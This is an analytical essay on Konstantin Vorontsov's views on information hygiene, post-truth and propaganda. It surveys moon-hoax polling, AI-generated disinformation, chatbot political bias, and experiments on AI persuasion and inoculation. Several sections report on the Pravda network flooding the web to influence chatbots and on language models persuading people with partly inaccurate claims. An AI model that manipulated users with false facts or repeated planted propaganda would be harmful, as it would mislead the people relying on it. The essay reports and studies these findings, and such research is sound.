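# Konstantin Vorontsov on information hygiene and defence against manipulation

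## Who is Konstantin Vorontsov, and what does he mean by information hygiene?

Konstantin Vyacheslavovich Vorontsov is a Russian machine-learning researcher and a professor of the Russian Academy of Sciences who teaches at Moscow State University. He argues that people must learn to recognise manipulation, propaganda and information warfare (a sustained campaign to weaken an opponent by changing what its people believe and value), and that software should help them do it. He calls the personal side of this defence "information hygiene", which means making a habit of checking where a claim comes from, who gains by it and what ideology lies behind it. He shares his name with a Russian diplomat.

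### Career and the 2021 talk

Vorontsov graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1994, defended his PhD in 1999 and defended a dissertation for the Doctor of Science, a higher Russian degree, in 2010, according to the short biography *Konstantin Vorontsov*. He created the website MachineLearning.ru and has taught machine learning at the internet company Yandex's School of Data Analysis, according to the school's own *Konstantin Vorontsov*. By August 2024 he headed a laboratory of machine learning and semantic analysis at Moscow State University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, one department at that university and two at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, according to the title slide of a talk on teaching, Vorontsov (2024), *О преподавании искусственного интеллекта и машинного обучения*.

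His technical speciality is topic modelling, in which a program uses the words in a large collection of documents to infer its topics and how much of each topic every document contains. *AutoTM 2.0* (2024), a paper on a later topic-modelling tool, cites him for additive regularisation and for BigARTM, an open-source library he wrote with four colleagues. Ordinary topic modelling selects the topics that make the observed words most probable. The additive method, which *Iterative Improvement of an Additively Regularized Topic Model* (2024) sets out, maximises L + τ₁R₁ + τ₂R₂ + …, where L measures the fit to the words, each R represents a further requirement, and each τ is the weight the researcher gives that requirement. One common requirement is that the topics differ from each other.

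On 23 November 2021, Vorontsov spoke to the Presidium, the governing body of the Russian Academy of Sciences, at a meeting on artificial intelligence and information security. *Искусственный интеллект в контексте информационной безопасности* (Russian Academy of Sciences, 2021) lists his talk among the speeches that followed two main reports, one on the security of AI technologies and the other on cybersecurity. In his slides, *Технологии искусственного интеллекта и безопасность информационного пространства* ("AI technologies and the security of the information space") (Vorontsov, 2021), he asked instead how language technology might protect a society from lies, and he named topic modelling as one way to sort texts by the opinions in them. The Presidium took note of the speeches. Its resolution called for a method of rating trust in AI and for new laboratories, but none of its items mentions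 fakes or propaganda.

An undated interview with Scientific Russia, a science news site, gives the fullest account of Vorontsov's views. The interviewer opens with a remark Vorontsov had made to the Presidium, and Vorontsov's description of the meeting matches the one held in November 2021. He also says that he and his colleagues "are establishing" a laboratory at the university's AI institute to study fakes and manipulative speech. If that is the laboratory he headed by August 2024, the interview took place between those two dates.

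### The diagnosis

Vorontsov had said that information technology had escaped control. His slide gives this as a precondition of "post-truth", in which emotion and personal belief shape public opinion more than facts do. In the interview, he worried that people would misread the remark, and he set out the argument again from the beginning.

Only media professionals used to be able to reach millions of people. Now anyone with some technical skill can do it, and for now nobody holds these new publishers responsible for accuracy. They spread rumours, pseudoscience, honest mistakes and paid-for lies. "We tend to believe the lies that are pleasing or comforting to us," Vorontsov told Scientific Russia, and he thinks this is human nature when people don't consciously keep it in check. Smartphones now spread such stories almost instantly, much faster than gossip once did.

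Vorontsov also describes the "irrefutable lie", a somewhat misleading name for falsehoods that people can refute, and often have, but that keep circulating anyway. He argues that someone searching for the truth finds several versions of the lie, the rebuttals, and the rebuttals of the rebuttals, which can all sound convincing. The one true account is hard to pick out among any number of false ones, and he adds that machine-made fakes increase that number. He had earlier told the Presidium that a lie people keep repeating finds supporters even after it has been exposed.

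The chain ends with the "information bubble", where people mostly meet claims that confirm what they already believe. Vorontsov describes large sections of society locked into their prejudices or conspiracy theories. In his view, search engines, social media, recommendation systems and advertising networks contribute heavily to this, though he says that both bubbles and irrefutable lies began as social phenomena. That is all he meant by technology running out of control. He firmly blames people, and compares information technology to an axe, which can be used to build a house or kill an old woman.

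Khrul (2022), in *«Постправда» в глобальном контексте*, argued that the term "post-truth" contains a logical and an ontological error, and asked scholars to examine closely whether it explains anything. One obvious worry is that "post" implies an earlier age of truth. Vorontsov's argument can work without the word, since he says that people have lied to each other throughout history but that the form and scale of the lying have changed.

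A harder problem is who Vorontsov holds responsible for post-truth. In most of the interview, he describes it as growing out of a common taste for comfort and an easy way to indulge it, without anyone having created it on purpose. On his slides, however, he called it an instrument of "soft power" in hybrid wars that destroys a society's "sociocultural code". Both could be true, since a propagandist can exploit a weakness without having created it, but only the second claim needs evidence of somebody's intent. He tells Scientific Russia that in the 1990s "they" began to change Russia's values and imposed an inferiority complex on the nation, but he does not say who they were or how he knows.

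### The moon landing

His main example of a lie that people still believe after it has been refuted is the theory that the United States faked the moon landing. He says about half of Russians believe it, citing a survey by the Russian Public Opinion Research Center (VCIOM).

The figure is sound, and probably refers to a telephone poll of 1,600 adults that VCIOM carried out in July 2020. The news agency TASS reported in *Half of all Russians thinks US moon landing a hoax, poll reveals* that 49% called the landing a hoax and 31% thought it genuine. Two years earlier, VCIOM (2018) had found 57% and 24%. That poll asked respondents to choose between two statements, that American astronauts had landed on the moon or that there had been no landing and the American government had made a fake documentary; 19% said they did not know. A forced choice like this groups people who are mildly suspicious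 with those who are convinced, so "about half" is better read as the share who lean towards the theory than as the share who would defend it.

VCIOM found disbelief at every level of education: 53% among people who had not finished secondary school, 65% among those who had, and 49% among those with at least some university education. Even respondents who thought scientists mostly tell the truth were more likely to deny the landing (46%) than to accept it (38%). Vorontsov says some government officials believe the theory too, but these breakdowns can neither confirm that nor rule it out.

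Vorontsov thinks the moon-hoax theory lasts because people enjoy thinking of a geopolitical adversary as weak and deceitful. Two comparisons support him. In the 2018 poll, 93% of Russians agreed that the Earth is round and only 3% that it is flat, so most of those who rejected the moon landing were rejecting a rival's achievement rather than astronomy in general. The theory is also much less popular in the United States, where YouGov found in 2021 that 12% of adults thought the landing was definitely or probably faked. The pollsters asked different questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the two countries.

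Comfort of this kind does not explain every popular conspiracy theory. A 2026 survey by the Znanie Society, a Russian public-education organisation, found that 42% of respondents believed healthcare corporations were hiding cures for deadly diseases and 27% thought 5G towers were harmful to health, according to NeMoskva's *More than half of Russians believe in at least one conspiracy theory* (2026). Neither belief is pleasant. The political scientist Mikhail Vinogradov told NeMoskva instead that a chaotic world makes people want order, and that believing in a hidden plot provides it. Vorontsov could accept this as another form of comfort, but "comforting" would then cover frightening beliefs as well as flattering ones, and the explanation would predict much less.

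In the same survey, 35% of respondents denied the moon landing. A different organisation ran it, so the three Russian figures do not make a proper trend. But VCIOM's own two polls show a fall of eight percentage points in two years, well outside the 2.2-point margin of error stated for the first. The theory has survived hundreds of refutations, as Vorontsov says, but it has also been losing believers, which the phrase "irrefutable lie" makes easy to forget.

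### Do algorithms make the bubbles?

The moon theory is a weaker example of a bubble. If half the population believes it, including about half of the university-educated, believers probably have colleagues and relatives who disagree with them. A bubble would explain why refutations fail to reach them, but a simpler possibility is that the refutations do reach them and they prefer the theory. That explanation requires only Vorontsov's point about comforting claims, and no algorithm.

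Age is a rough proxy for the influence of technology, assuming that young people spend more of their time on recommendation feeds. In the Russian poll of 2020, 57% of those aged 18 to 24 accepted that the moon landing happened, against 31% of all adults, and the Znanie Society found that people over 60 were the most inclined to conspiracy theories generally. If feeds were the main cause, we would expect the opposite. Older Russians may well have met the moon theory on television or in print. In the United States, however, YouGov found that 17% of people under 30 and 21% of those aged 30 to 44 believed the landing was a hoax, both above the national figure. Age therefore gives no consistent answer. The difference between the two countries is more informative, since Americans use search engines and social media too, so something other than the technology must account for most of the fourfold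 gap.

In Vorontsov's defence, he claimed less than the word "bubble" suggests. He told Scientific Russia that the phenomenon was social in origin and that technology contributes to it. A system that offers people more of what they already like could strengthen a national prejudice without having created it, and polls taken at a single moment would not show the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to change some people's feeds, leave other people's alone, and compare what the two groups come to believe. Vorontsov cites no such experiment in the interview, so his claim that recommendation systems contribute "largely" is a plausible guess about the size of their effect, and the moon landing example does little to support it.

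### The questions

Vorontsov uses "information hygiene" to mean taking care of one's judgement. He first proposes a routine of questions to ask about any claim, which are how one knows it, what the source is, whether the source has an interest in distorting the information, and whether there is an ideology behind it. *Информационная гигиена* (Eremin, 2020), published in a Russian medical journal, had already used the term to mean protecting health against such things as internet addiction and depression linked to social networks.

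The moon theory shows how the questions work. Someone who believes the landing was faked might answer the first by recalling a video that a friend sent. The second leads to whoever made the video, who may know nothing about spaceflight. The third brings up the maker's income from viewers or standing among followers. As for ideology, the video fits a worldview in which America is powerful only because it lies. These answers give the believer good reason to look for better evidence.

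But a conspiracy theorist can put the same questions to the official account. The source is the American government, which had an enormous interest in winning the space race, and there was certainly an ideology behind it. The last two questions therefore lead to the hoax theory, although a motive for lying is only a reason to check a claim and doesn't prove it false. To separate the two accounts, the person asking has to use the first question and go on to what anyone could know independently of NASA, such as from the moon rocks that laboratories in other countries have studied or the reflectors on the lunar surface from which observatories still bounce lasers.

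Vorontsov's definitions also weaken the fourth question as a test of truth. He holds that "propaganda" and "ideology" were originally neutral words. He defines propaganda as the spreading of ideas, and an ideology as a consistent picture of the world that moves people to act. He has an ideology himself, and told Scientific Russia that he had started a blog called *Civilizational Ideology*. On these definitions, finding an ideology behind a claim is useful for learning whose purposes the claim serves, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

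He does not always put truth first, either. He approves of how China dealt with the memory of Mao Zedong, whose decisions it officially judged 70% correct and 30% incorrect. He says the ratio is "all made up" but calls it positive propaganda, because it let people look ahead without despising their past. A reader who applied his four questions to that ratio would have to reject it. He describes information hygiene as protection against false beliefs, but he also wants to protect a nation's confidence in itself, and in this case he is content to use a falsehood to do it.

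People are usually advised to think critically and to think for themselves. Vorontsov calls these "empty words", although he recommends critical thinking earlier in the same interview. He objects that the advice changes nobody's behaviour. Nine people in ten consider themselves smarter than average, he says (without giving a source), and each of us is similarly sure that we already think for ourselves. So the people who most need the advice assume it is meant for others, and stay in the bubble.

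His questions are better than the slogan because they require specific answers, and people can more easily fool themselves into thinking they have been critical than into thinking they have named a source. His own objection still partly applies, since people can choose to ask the questions only about claims they dislike and feel more rigorous for it. He also does not expect the routine to be enough by itself. He says everyone now has to play detective over everything from a purchase to trust in the authorities, and people do not have the time, energy or skills for it.

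## How does generative AI change the danger he describes?

Vorontsov doubts that people have the time or skill to check everything they read, and generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) gives them more to check. In his interview with Scientific Russia, he worried mainly about the amount of material. By April 2024, when the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted him, he also worried that people tend to believe chatbots, which make mistakes.

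### Decoys

The interview does not mention ChatGPT, so it probably took place before OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. Vorontsov described neural networks trained on billions of news items that could produce similar ones. He told Scientific Russia that such a network has no knowledge of the outside world and only links words together, but that ordinary people would take its output for real news. He said it could generate millions of fake stories a minute, and compared this to launching a missile along with decoys that mislead the air defences. A reader who meets 200 false versions of one event likewise struggles to pick out the real one.

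Deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings of real people, also worried him because anyone can become the subject of a compromising video and then have to prove that something never happened. He does not raise the reverse problem, that a guilty person can now call a genuine video fake. *Dipfakes as a social threat* (2025), a survey of 33 Russian experts, found that they considered "digital hygiene" the most effective prevention. That is close to Vorontsov's own remedy, but the survey measured expert opinion, not whether the habits work.

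Here too he blames the people who use the technology, which he calls merely "unlucky" to have arrived in the post-truth era.

The comparison with decoys has a weakness. Decoys work because an air defence crew has to treat every object on the radar as a possible warhead, but readers ignore most of what is published. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made roughly this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that the internet already holds far more misinformation than people consume, and that a small minority who want it do most of the consuming, so extra supply will mostly go unread. They also thought better quality would add little, since a real photograph with a false caption already convinces people who want to believe it.

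Vorontsov's own account of comforting lies supports them. If people believe what pleases them, the thousandth flattering story adds little to the first. His better reply concerns people who look for the truth, since they have to examine whatever their search turns up. The number of false versions matters for these people, who are probably few.

Generative AI has had mixed results in real propaganda campaigns. In May 2024 OpenAI disclosed the first confirmed Russian disinformation campaigns to use it, and Dubow (2024), in *Embarrassingly for the Kremlin, Russian AI Isn’t Good Enough for Its Own Disinformation*, reported that they had drawn only hundreds of views and engagements across all platforms. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a more successful operation, a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet and in 2023 began using OpenAI's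 models to rewrite articles. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Both results make sense if AI has made propaganda easier to write but has not made it easier to find an audience.

Some propagandists may no longer need a human audience. *Don't ask ChatGPT* (Danshyna, 2025) reports that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is about seven a minute, far fewer than the millions Vorontsov describes but still more than anyone could read. One purpose of the network is to influence chatbots, which draw on text from across the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's claims in 33% of cases.

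Vorontsov's account of decoys fits this tactic better than it fits anything aimed at people, because software keeps collecting web pages where a person would get bored and stop reading. But NewsGuard asked about falsehoods it already knew the network had spread, so its figure of a third is not the error rate for news in general. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attributed these references mainly to a shortage of better sources on those subjects. The flood therefore matters most on subjects about which reputable outlets have published little.

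### Fluent and wrong

Sputnik published *Why Russia's Approach to Artificial Intelligence May Save Civilization* on 22 April 2024. The article promotes Russian AI and mixes Vorontsov's remarks with statements by Vladimir Putin and claims of its own. Vorontsov's remarks are probably a year older than the article. He mentions researchers who "in late March" had seen glimpses of general artificial intelligence in GPT-4, and a Microsoft team published such a claim in March 2023.

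Vorontsov's main point is that people trust chatbots too much. Because a chatbot writes meaningful text, they suppose that it thinks, knows a lot and has a personality. He says that all of this is untrue and that a chatbot only decides which word to generate next. People who have "humanized" the software in this way hand over responsibility to it and stop checking its answers, even though it can "distort and mix facts in bizarre ways" and repeat falsehoods from the media it learned from. In the interview, he described a drop of truth lost in an ocean of lies. Here he attributes the same image to developers at Google, who he says became afraid of what their network might do.

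This is a different danger from the decoys. A decoy works on someone who is trying to sort true from false, while a trusted chatbot gives people a reason not to try. It also fits badly with his view that people create the threat and the technology is only a tool, because a chatbot can mislead a user when nobody intended it to. The same gap appears in the "law of the preservation of civilization" that he offers in the Sputnik article, which amounts to

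P ∝ E × T × N,

where P is the probability that a civilisation destroys itself, E the energy it generates, T its stock of existentially dangerous technologies, and N the number of people willing to do anything for power. He gives no units or data, so it is a way of stating an opinion rather than a law anyone could test. And because the terms multiply, the risk falls to zero if N does, which leaves no room for accidents. Yet he calls it an "anti-civilization phenomenon" when millions of people pick up the same misconception from a chatbot, and that needs no villain. Komashko (2024), in *ChatGPT, текст, информация*, a Russian legal scholar's analysis, disputes the idea that misinformation from chatbots could do civilisation irreparable damage.

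Some of what he said about the limits of these systems is out of date. He said that language models could not yet quote verbatim, link to primary sources or assess how reliable a source is. Chatbots that search the web now routinely quote pages and link to them. His earlier remark that a network knows nothing of the outside world no longer fits a system that can look up this morning's news. He did predict the change, saying that merging language models with tools for quoting and fact-checking seemed inevitable.

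Judging sources has proved harder. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems appeared in 20%. Newer models may do better, but sourcing faults matter because a link makes an answer look as though somebody has checked it.

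The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state sources, many of them under EU sanctions, according to *AI manipulation*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Citing a source doesn't mean endorsing it, and an answer about the Kremlin's position should cite the Kremlin. But a user who wants to know what happened needs to know whether the answer is reporting the Kremlin's position or relying on it for facts. This is where the third of Vorontsov's four questions applies, whether the source has an interest in distorting the information.

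### Two rules for chatbots

Vorontsov also says that a chatbot can be politically biased, depending on the material it was trained on. He cites a study that described ChatGPT's views as those of an average software engineer from the San Francisco Bay Area, left-leaning and environmentalist. Sputnik cites another study, *More human than human* (2023), which found a systematic bias towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain.

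One likely cause is the balance of languages in the training text. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that ChatGPT's training text contained ten times more English than Russian, which makes its answers more likely to sound like English-language media. Russian makes up about 5% of online data, so a developer who wanted to reverse the balance would have to give up most of the text that makes the leading models good.

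In response, Vorontsov proposes two rules for chatbots. The first is neutrality. A chatbot should show the reasonable positions of all parties to a social conflict, because otherwise it becomes a tool for making the conflict worse. The second is that a chatbot should not mislead people, so it would have to quote, check facts, judge sources and identify fakes.

A month after the Sputnik article, Russian officials were arguing over a rule much like the first one. Valery Fadeyev, who heads the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that two Russian assistants, Yandex's Alisa and VKontakte's Marusia, would not answer questions about the war. His examples were "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants for avoiding politics* (2024). He had expected propaganda from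 ChatGPT and was surprised that it gave both sides' opinions.

Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the question was the best the company could do for now, since a bad answer would probably have got the assistant banned. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) took this as a hint at the risk of prosecution under wartime censorship. Another member of the council, Igor Ashmanov, objected to Fadeyev's standard itself. He said a child "should have one answer" and saw no sense in telling the child that one source says the Russians killed everyone in Bucha and another says it is an American and Ukrainian fake.

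By Fadeyev's account, an American chatbot came closer to Vorontsov's rule than the Russian ones did. Sputnik presents Russia as the country that can offer more responsible AI, but fear of the authorities kept Alisa quiet, and no design principle can remove that fear. Vorontsov doesn't discuss this obstacle in the article. He also might not always side with Fadeyev. His rule plainly conflicts with Ashmanov's single answer, but his praise for China's invented verdict on Mao shows some sympathy for giving the public one convenient version.

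Bucha also shows how the two rules can conflict. Who should govern Donbas is a political question, and a chatbot can accurately report what Russia claims, what Ukraine claims and what most other governments recognise. Whether Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha is a question of fact, and the evidence that they did is overwhelming. A chatbot that presented the killings and the claim that they were faked as two reasonable positions would satisfy a crude version of the first rule and break the second. The word "reasonable" can prevent this, provided that facts come first and neutrality applies only to what they leave open. Vorontsov would surely treat the moon landing that way, however many Russians reject it. He doesn't say who decides what is reasonable, and each side in a war would want to decide that itself.

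By March 2025 Fadeyev was no longer satisfied and was calling ChatGPT's answers "harsh, ideological", according to *ChatGPT is Russophobic* (2025). The model may have changed, or he may have asked it different things. A single answer can't settle the matter. Baysha and Trofimov (2026) also examined only one text, a ChatGPT report on the conflict in Ukraine, in *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* ("On the ideological biases of generative AI"). They concluded that it was a black-and-white narrative that reproduced a negative Western image of Russia. Their close reading can show that the report is slanted, but not how often ChatGPT writes such texts.

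*Stochastic lies* (2024) audited Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat with prompts about common Russian disinformation narratives. Accuracy differed widely between the chatbots, and answers to the same prompt varied enough that chance could decide whether a user saw false information. A fair test of Vorontsov's first rule would therefore involve asking the same questions many times, in several languages, and counting how often the answers were false.

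Vorontsov would like chatbots to go further than neutrality, reducing polarisation and destroying information bubbles. A chatbot that tries to pull users out of their bubbles is trying to change what they believe, rather than laying out every side and leaving them to make up their own minds.

### How well can a chatbot persuade?

Chatbots are good at changing what people believe. In the largest set of experiments so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after. For the treatment group, the researchers told the model to argue for a particular side. They then compared that group's final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive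 conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The average effect across conditions was 9.4 percentage points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. So the static fake story that worried Vorontsov in the interview is the weaker form of AI persuasion.

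The model was more persuasive when it gave people information, or what looked like information. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Fitting arguments to each person's profile, which many people expect to be the danger, added less than half a point on average. These results don't fit well with Vorontsov's view that Brexit and the 2016 American election showed how to persuade opponents "without any arguments or facts, through emotion alone". A referendum campaign differs from a nine-minute chat, but a propagandist with a chatbot would do better to supply plenty of apparent facts.

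Many of those facts were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions and 62% when it was told to use information. With that instruction, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to put Vorontsov's four questions to each one in nine minutes.

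The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it persuaded people no better. A model pushed to produce more facts apparently runs out of true ones. If so, a developer who makes a chatbot more convincing could unintentionally make it less truthful.

The method also doesn't require a large commercial model. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve replies, and the second model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective conditions would move people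 by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. Almost 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

Two papers from 2026 extend the result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured behaviour as well as opinion and found sizable effects on both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI beat skilled human persuaders, so it no longer seems that any practised campaigner could match these effects.

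The argument that attention is the real limit still holds, but in a narrower form. Participants in the 2025 experiments were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues write that perhaps the most important constraint is that people may not choose to spend long on demanding political discussions with a machine. This is a good reason to doubt that a propaganda chatbot would attract many users. It is less reassuring about the assistants people already consult every day, because their owners would not need to attract users.

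### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

The same ability can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

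Vorontsov says that some lies still persuade people after being refuted. This experiment suggests that weaknesses in the refutations are part of the reason. A general article about the moon landing may not mention the photograph that convinced a particular reader, while a chatbot can ask what convinced them and respond to that. Still, belief fell by a fifth, which left most participants believing to some degree, and the participants were Americans who had agreed to the conversation. A Russian who enjoys thinking of a rival as a fraud might not be willing to finish one.

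The technique does not favour the truth by itself, either. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. But when the researchers instructed it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This supports Vorontsov's second rule, since the accuracy requirement hampered the chatbot mainly when it was arguing for something false.

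## What does he want people taught, and does such teaching work?

A chatbot that sticks to accurate information can help people give up false beliefs, but its owner has to require accuracy and the user has to agree to talk to it. Vorontsov also wants people to be able to protect themselves, and thinks they should start learning how at school.

### The proposal

He told Scientific Russia that people need "generally accessible educational courses" on information hygiene, propaganda, manipulation and cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement). The courses would also cover the history of scientific knowledge and how delusions spread through society. He says people can learn these skills by analysing cases, and that schools should teach them as fundamental.

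The history of science is the most unusual item on his list, and he says it is full of examples of bias. The case of René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, would be a good one to teach. In 1903 he announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and other scientists soon reported seeing its effects. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed an essential prism in the dark, Blondlot kept reporting the same observations. A pupil who studies the episode learns that an intelligent, honest person can see what he hopes to see, and this lesson is harder to dismiss than advice to think critically.

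Vorontsov does not say at what age the lessons should begin, how many hours they need, who would teach them or how to tell whether they worked. He says rationality follows naturally from a good education as long as the student is motivated to seek the truth and isn't lazy. That condition would let a school blame any failure of the course on its pupils. He adds that the Soviet Union had enough people of this kind. He gives no evidence for this, and Soviet schools also taught an official ideology that pupils could not safely question.

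In his latest remarks about children, in July 2026, he said that banning neural networks for them does not work because people find ways around bans, according to RT's *Россиянам объяснили, почему детям бесполезно запрещать нейросети* ("Russians told why it is useless to ban neural networks for children"). He wants developers to build AI that can tell how old a user is and which subjects suit a child. Such AI is needed, since 80% of Russia's children constantly use AI assistants, according to digital ministry figures that Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported the same month. But a filter protects children only while they use that assistant, so it can't replace the lessons.

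### Which biases?

Vorontsov remarks that nine people in ten think themselves smarter than average. This is an example of overconfidence, though all nine could be right if "average" means the mean. If nine people score 100 on a test and one scores 50, the mean is 95 and nine of the ten are above it. But at most half of a group can be above the median, the score of the person in the middle, so if nine in ten place themselves in the top half, many are wrong. His figure is probably too high for intelligence. *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence* (Heck, Simons and Chabris, 2018) gives a lower one, which is still high enough for his argument. The better-known figure of about nine in ten comes from a 1981 study of how American drivers rated their own skill.

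He also says that biases can lead people to misinterpret information that is "true yet fragmented". Suppose a news channel reports every crime committed by immigrants and none committed by anyone else. Each report may be accurate, but viewers who judge how common something is by how easily they remember examples (the availability heuristic) will overestimate immigrant crime. Fact-checking each report would not reveal the problem, because it lies in which crimes the channel reports.

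The bias closest to his theory of comforting lies is "myside bias", the habit of judging claims more leniently when they suit one's own side. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether headlines were true. People were more inclined to call a headline true if it matched their politics or looked familiar. Analytical thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but political agreement influenced them more than it influenced other people. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* also found that people who reason more reflectively are better at recognising the truth but no less prone to myside bias.

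This is awkward for Vorontsov. If people believe the moon-landing theory because it flatters Russia, teaching them to reason better may not change their minds, or may give them better arguments for it. This also suggests that the cases he wants pupils to study should include some that their own side would rather not discuss.

### What schools and universities already teach

Vorontsov says that Russian schools and universities lack such courses. For universities, this was an exaggeration even when he said it. *The Methodology of Teaching News Literacy for Different Audiences in Russia* (Kolchina, 2018) describes a news-literacy course that HSE University in Moscow ran from 2013 to 2017. In 2021–22 HSE offered an elective on manipulative technologies in the media with 76 contact hours. A later elective, *Consumer Information Manipulation*, has 48 hours and is open to every student. Maslov and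 Tikhonov (2022) wrote a teaching manual on cognitive biases and critical thinking for Kazan Federal University. But electives mostly attract students who are already interested, so his claim is stronger if he meant that most people never take such a course.

On 22 December 2022 the government approved a "Concept" for developing a culture of information security among citizens. Bylevskiy takes this document as a starting point in *Culturological reconstruction of ChatGPT's socio-cultural threats and information security of Russian citizens*. He wants schools, the press, social advertising and messaging apps to explain how text generators work and why their output needs checking. He thinks the idea of ChatGPT as a superweapon of psychological warfare is overblown, and he worries more about leaks of confidential data and about users who face prosecution for spreading false information.

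"Information security" can mean something much narrower than what Vorontsov has in mind. Konobeev, a Russian education researcher, also proposes critical thinking as the basis of a cybersecurity course for schoolchildren. His slides begin with the rise in recorded IT crime, from 522,100 cases in 2022 to 765,400 in 2024. On such a course, a pupil could learn to recognise a fraudulent phone call without examining any propaganda.

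Who teaches the lessons matters even more. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, describes an animated film for Russian schools and colleges in which a persuasive classmate invites his friends to an unauthorised rally. The film presents reporting him to the police as the only correct response. Pavel Talankin, who worked at a school in the Chelyabinsk region, told the outlet that schools began receiving hundreds of propaganda manuals after the war in Ukraine started. Vorontsov's syllabus would have to reach pupils through the same schools, and he doesn't explain how it would avoid becoming another propaganda manual.

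Ukraine has the most relevant foreign experience. Its state education platform, Diia.Osvita, hosts *Very Verified*, a free online course on fake news, bots and the way lies exploit prejudice, which is close to the open course Vorontsov describes. In an earlier Ukrainian programme, Learn to Discern, the American non-profit IREX trained about 15,000 adults in 2015 and 2016. Murrock and colleagues (2018), in *Winning the War on State-Sponsored Propaganda*, compared participants with similar people a year and a half later. Participants were 13% more likely to identify and analyse a fake news story correctly, and 25% more likely to say that they checked several sources. The second figure is self-reported, and people who sign up for such training may differ from those who don't, but few evaluations measure results so long after the training. Not everyone regards this kind of teaching as neutral.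 *Issues of modern media culture and media literacy education*, a Russian paper, reports finding anti-Russian propaganda in many Ukrainian textbooks on the subject.

### Inoculation

Psychologists have tested "inoculation", or "prebunking", more than any other method. It involves showing people weakened examples of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. William McGuire developed the theory in 1961, according to *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025). He worked with college students on "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people had never needed to defend them.

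The procedure is modelled on vaccination. The teacher first warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to pay attention. The teacher then shows them a version of the attack too weak or silly to convince anyone and explains what is wrong with it. People who later meet the attack at full strength should have an answer ready. McGuire's early work dealt with attacks on particular beliefs, while most newer versions teach people to recognise general techniques, such as scapegoating or false choices, in the hope that the protection carries over to subjects the lesson didn't cover.

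The procedure does not require the protected belief to be true. The film about Stas follows the same steps, with a warning, a mild example of the opposing argument and a prepared response. Inoculation is a way of making people resist persuasion, and whether that helps them depends on who is trying to persuade them and of what.

Two of the best-known modern versions are a game and a set of videos. In the game, *Bad News*, the player runs a fake-news outlet and wins followers by using six manipulative techniques. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos, each about one technique. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022) reports tests of the videos in six randomised studies with 6,464 people, and then as YouTube advertisements in a field study of 22,632 users. The videos made people better at recognising the techniques,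 though the gain on YouTube was only about 5%.

### Discernment or distrust?

Recognising more fakes is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a pupil judges ten false headlines and ten true ones, before and after a lesson. The table shows two possible results.

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 6 | 2 | 14 |
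| After lesson A | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| After lesson B | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A test that used only false headlines would show the same improvement for both lessons, from 60% to 80%. But lesson A made the pupil more suspicious of everything, and only lesson B improved discernment, the ability to tell true or fair content from false or manipulative content.

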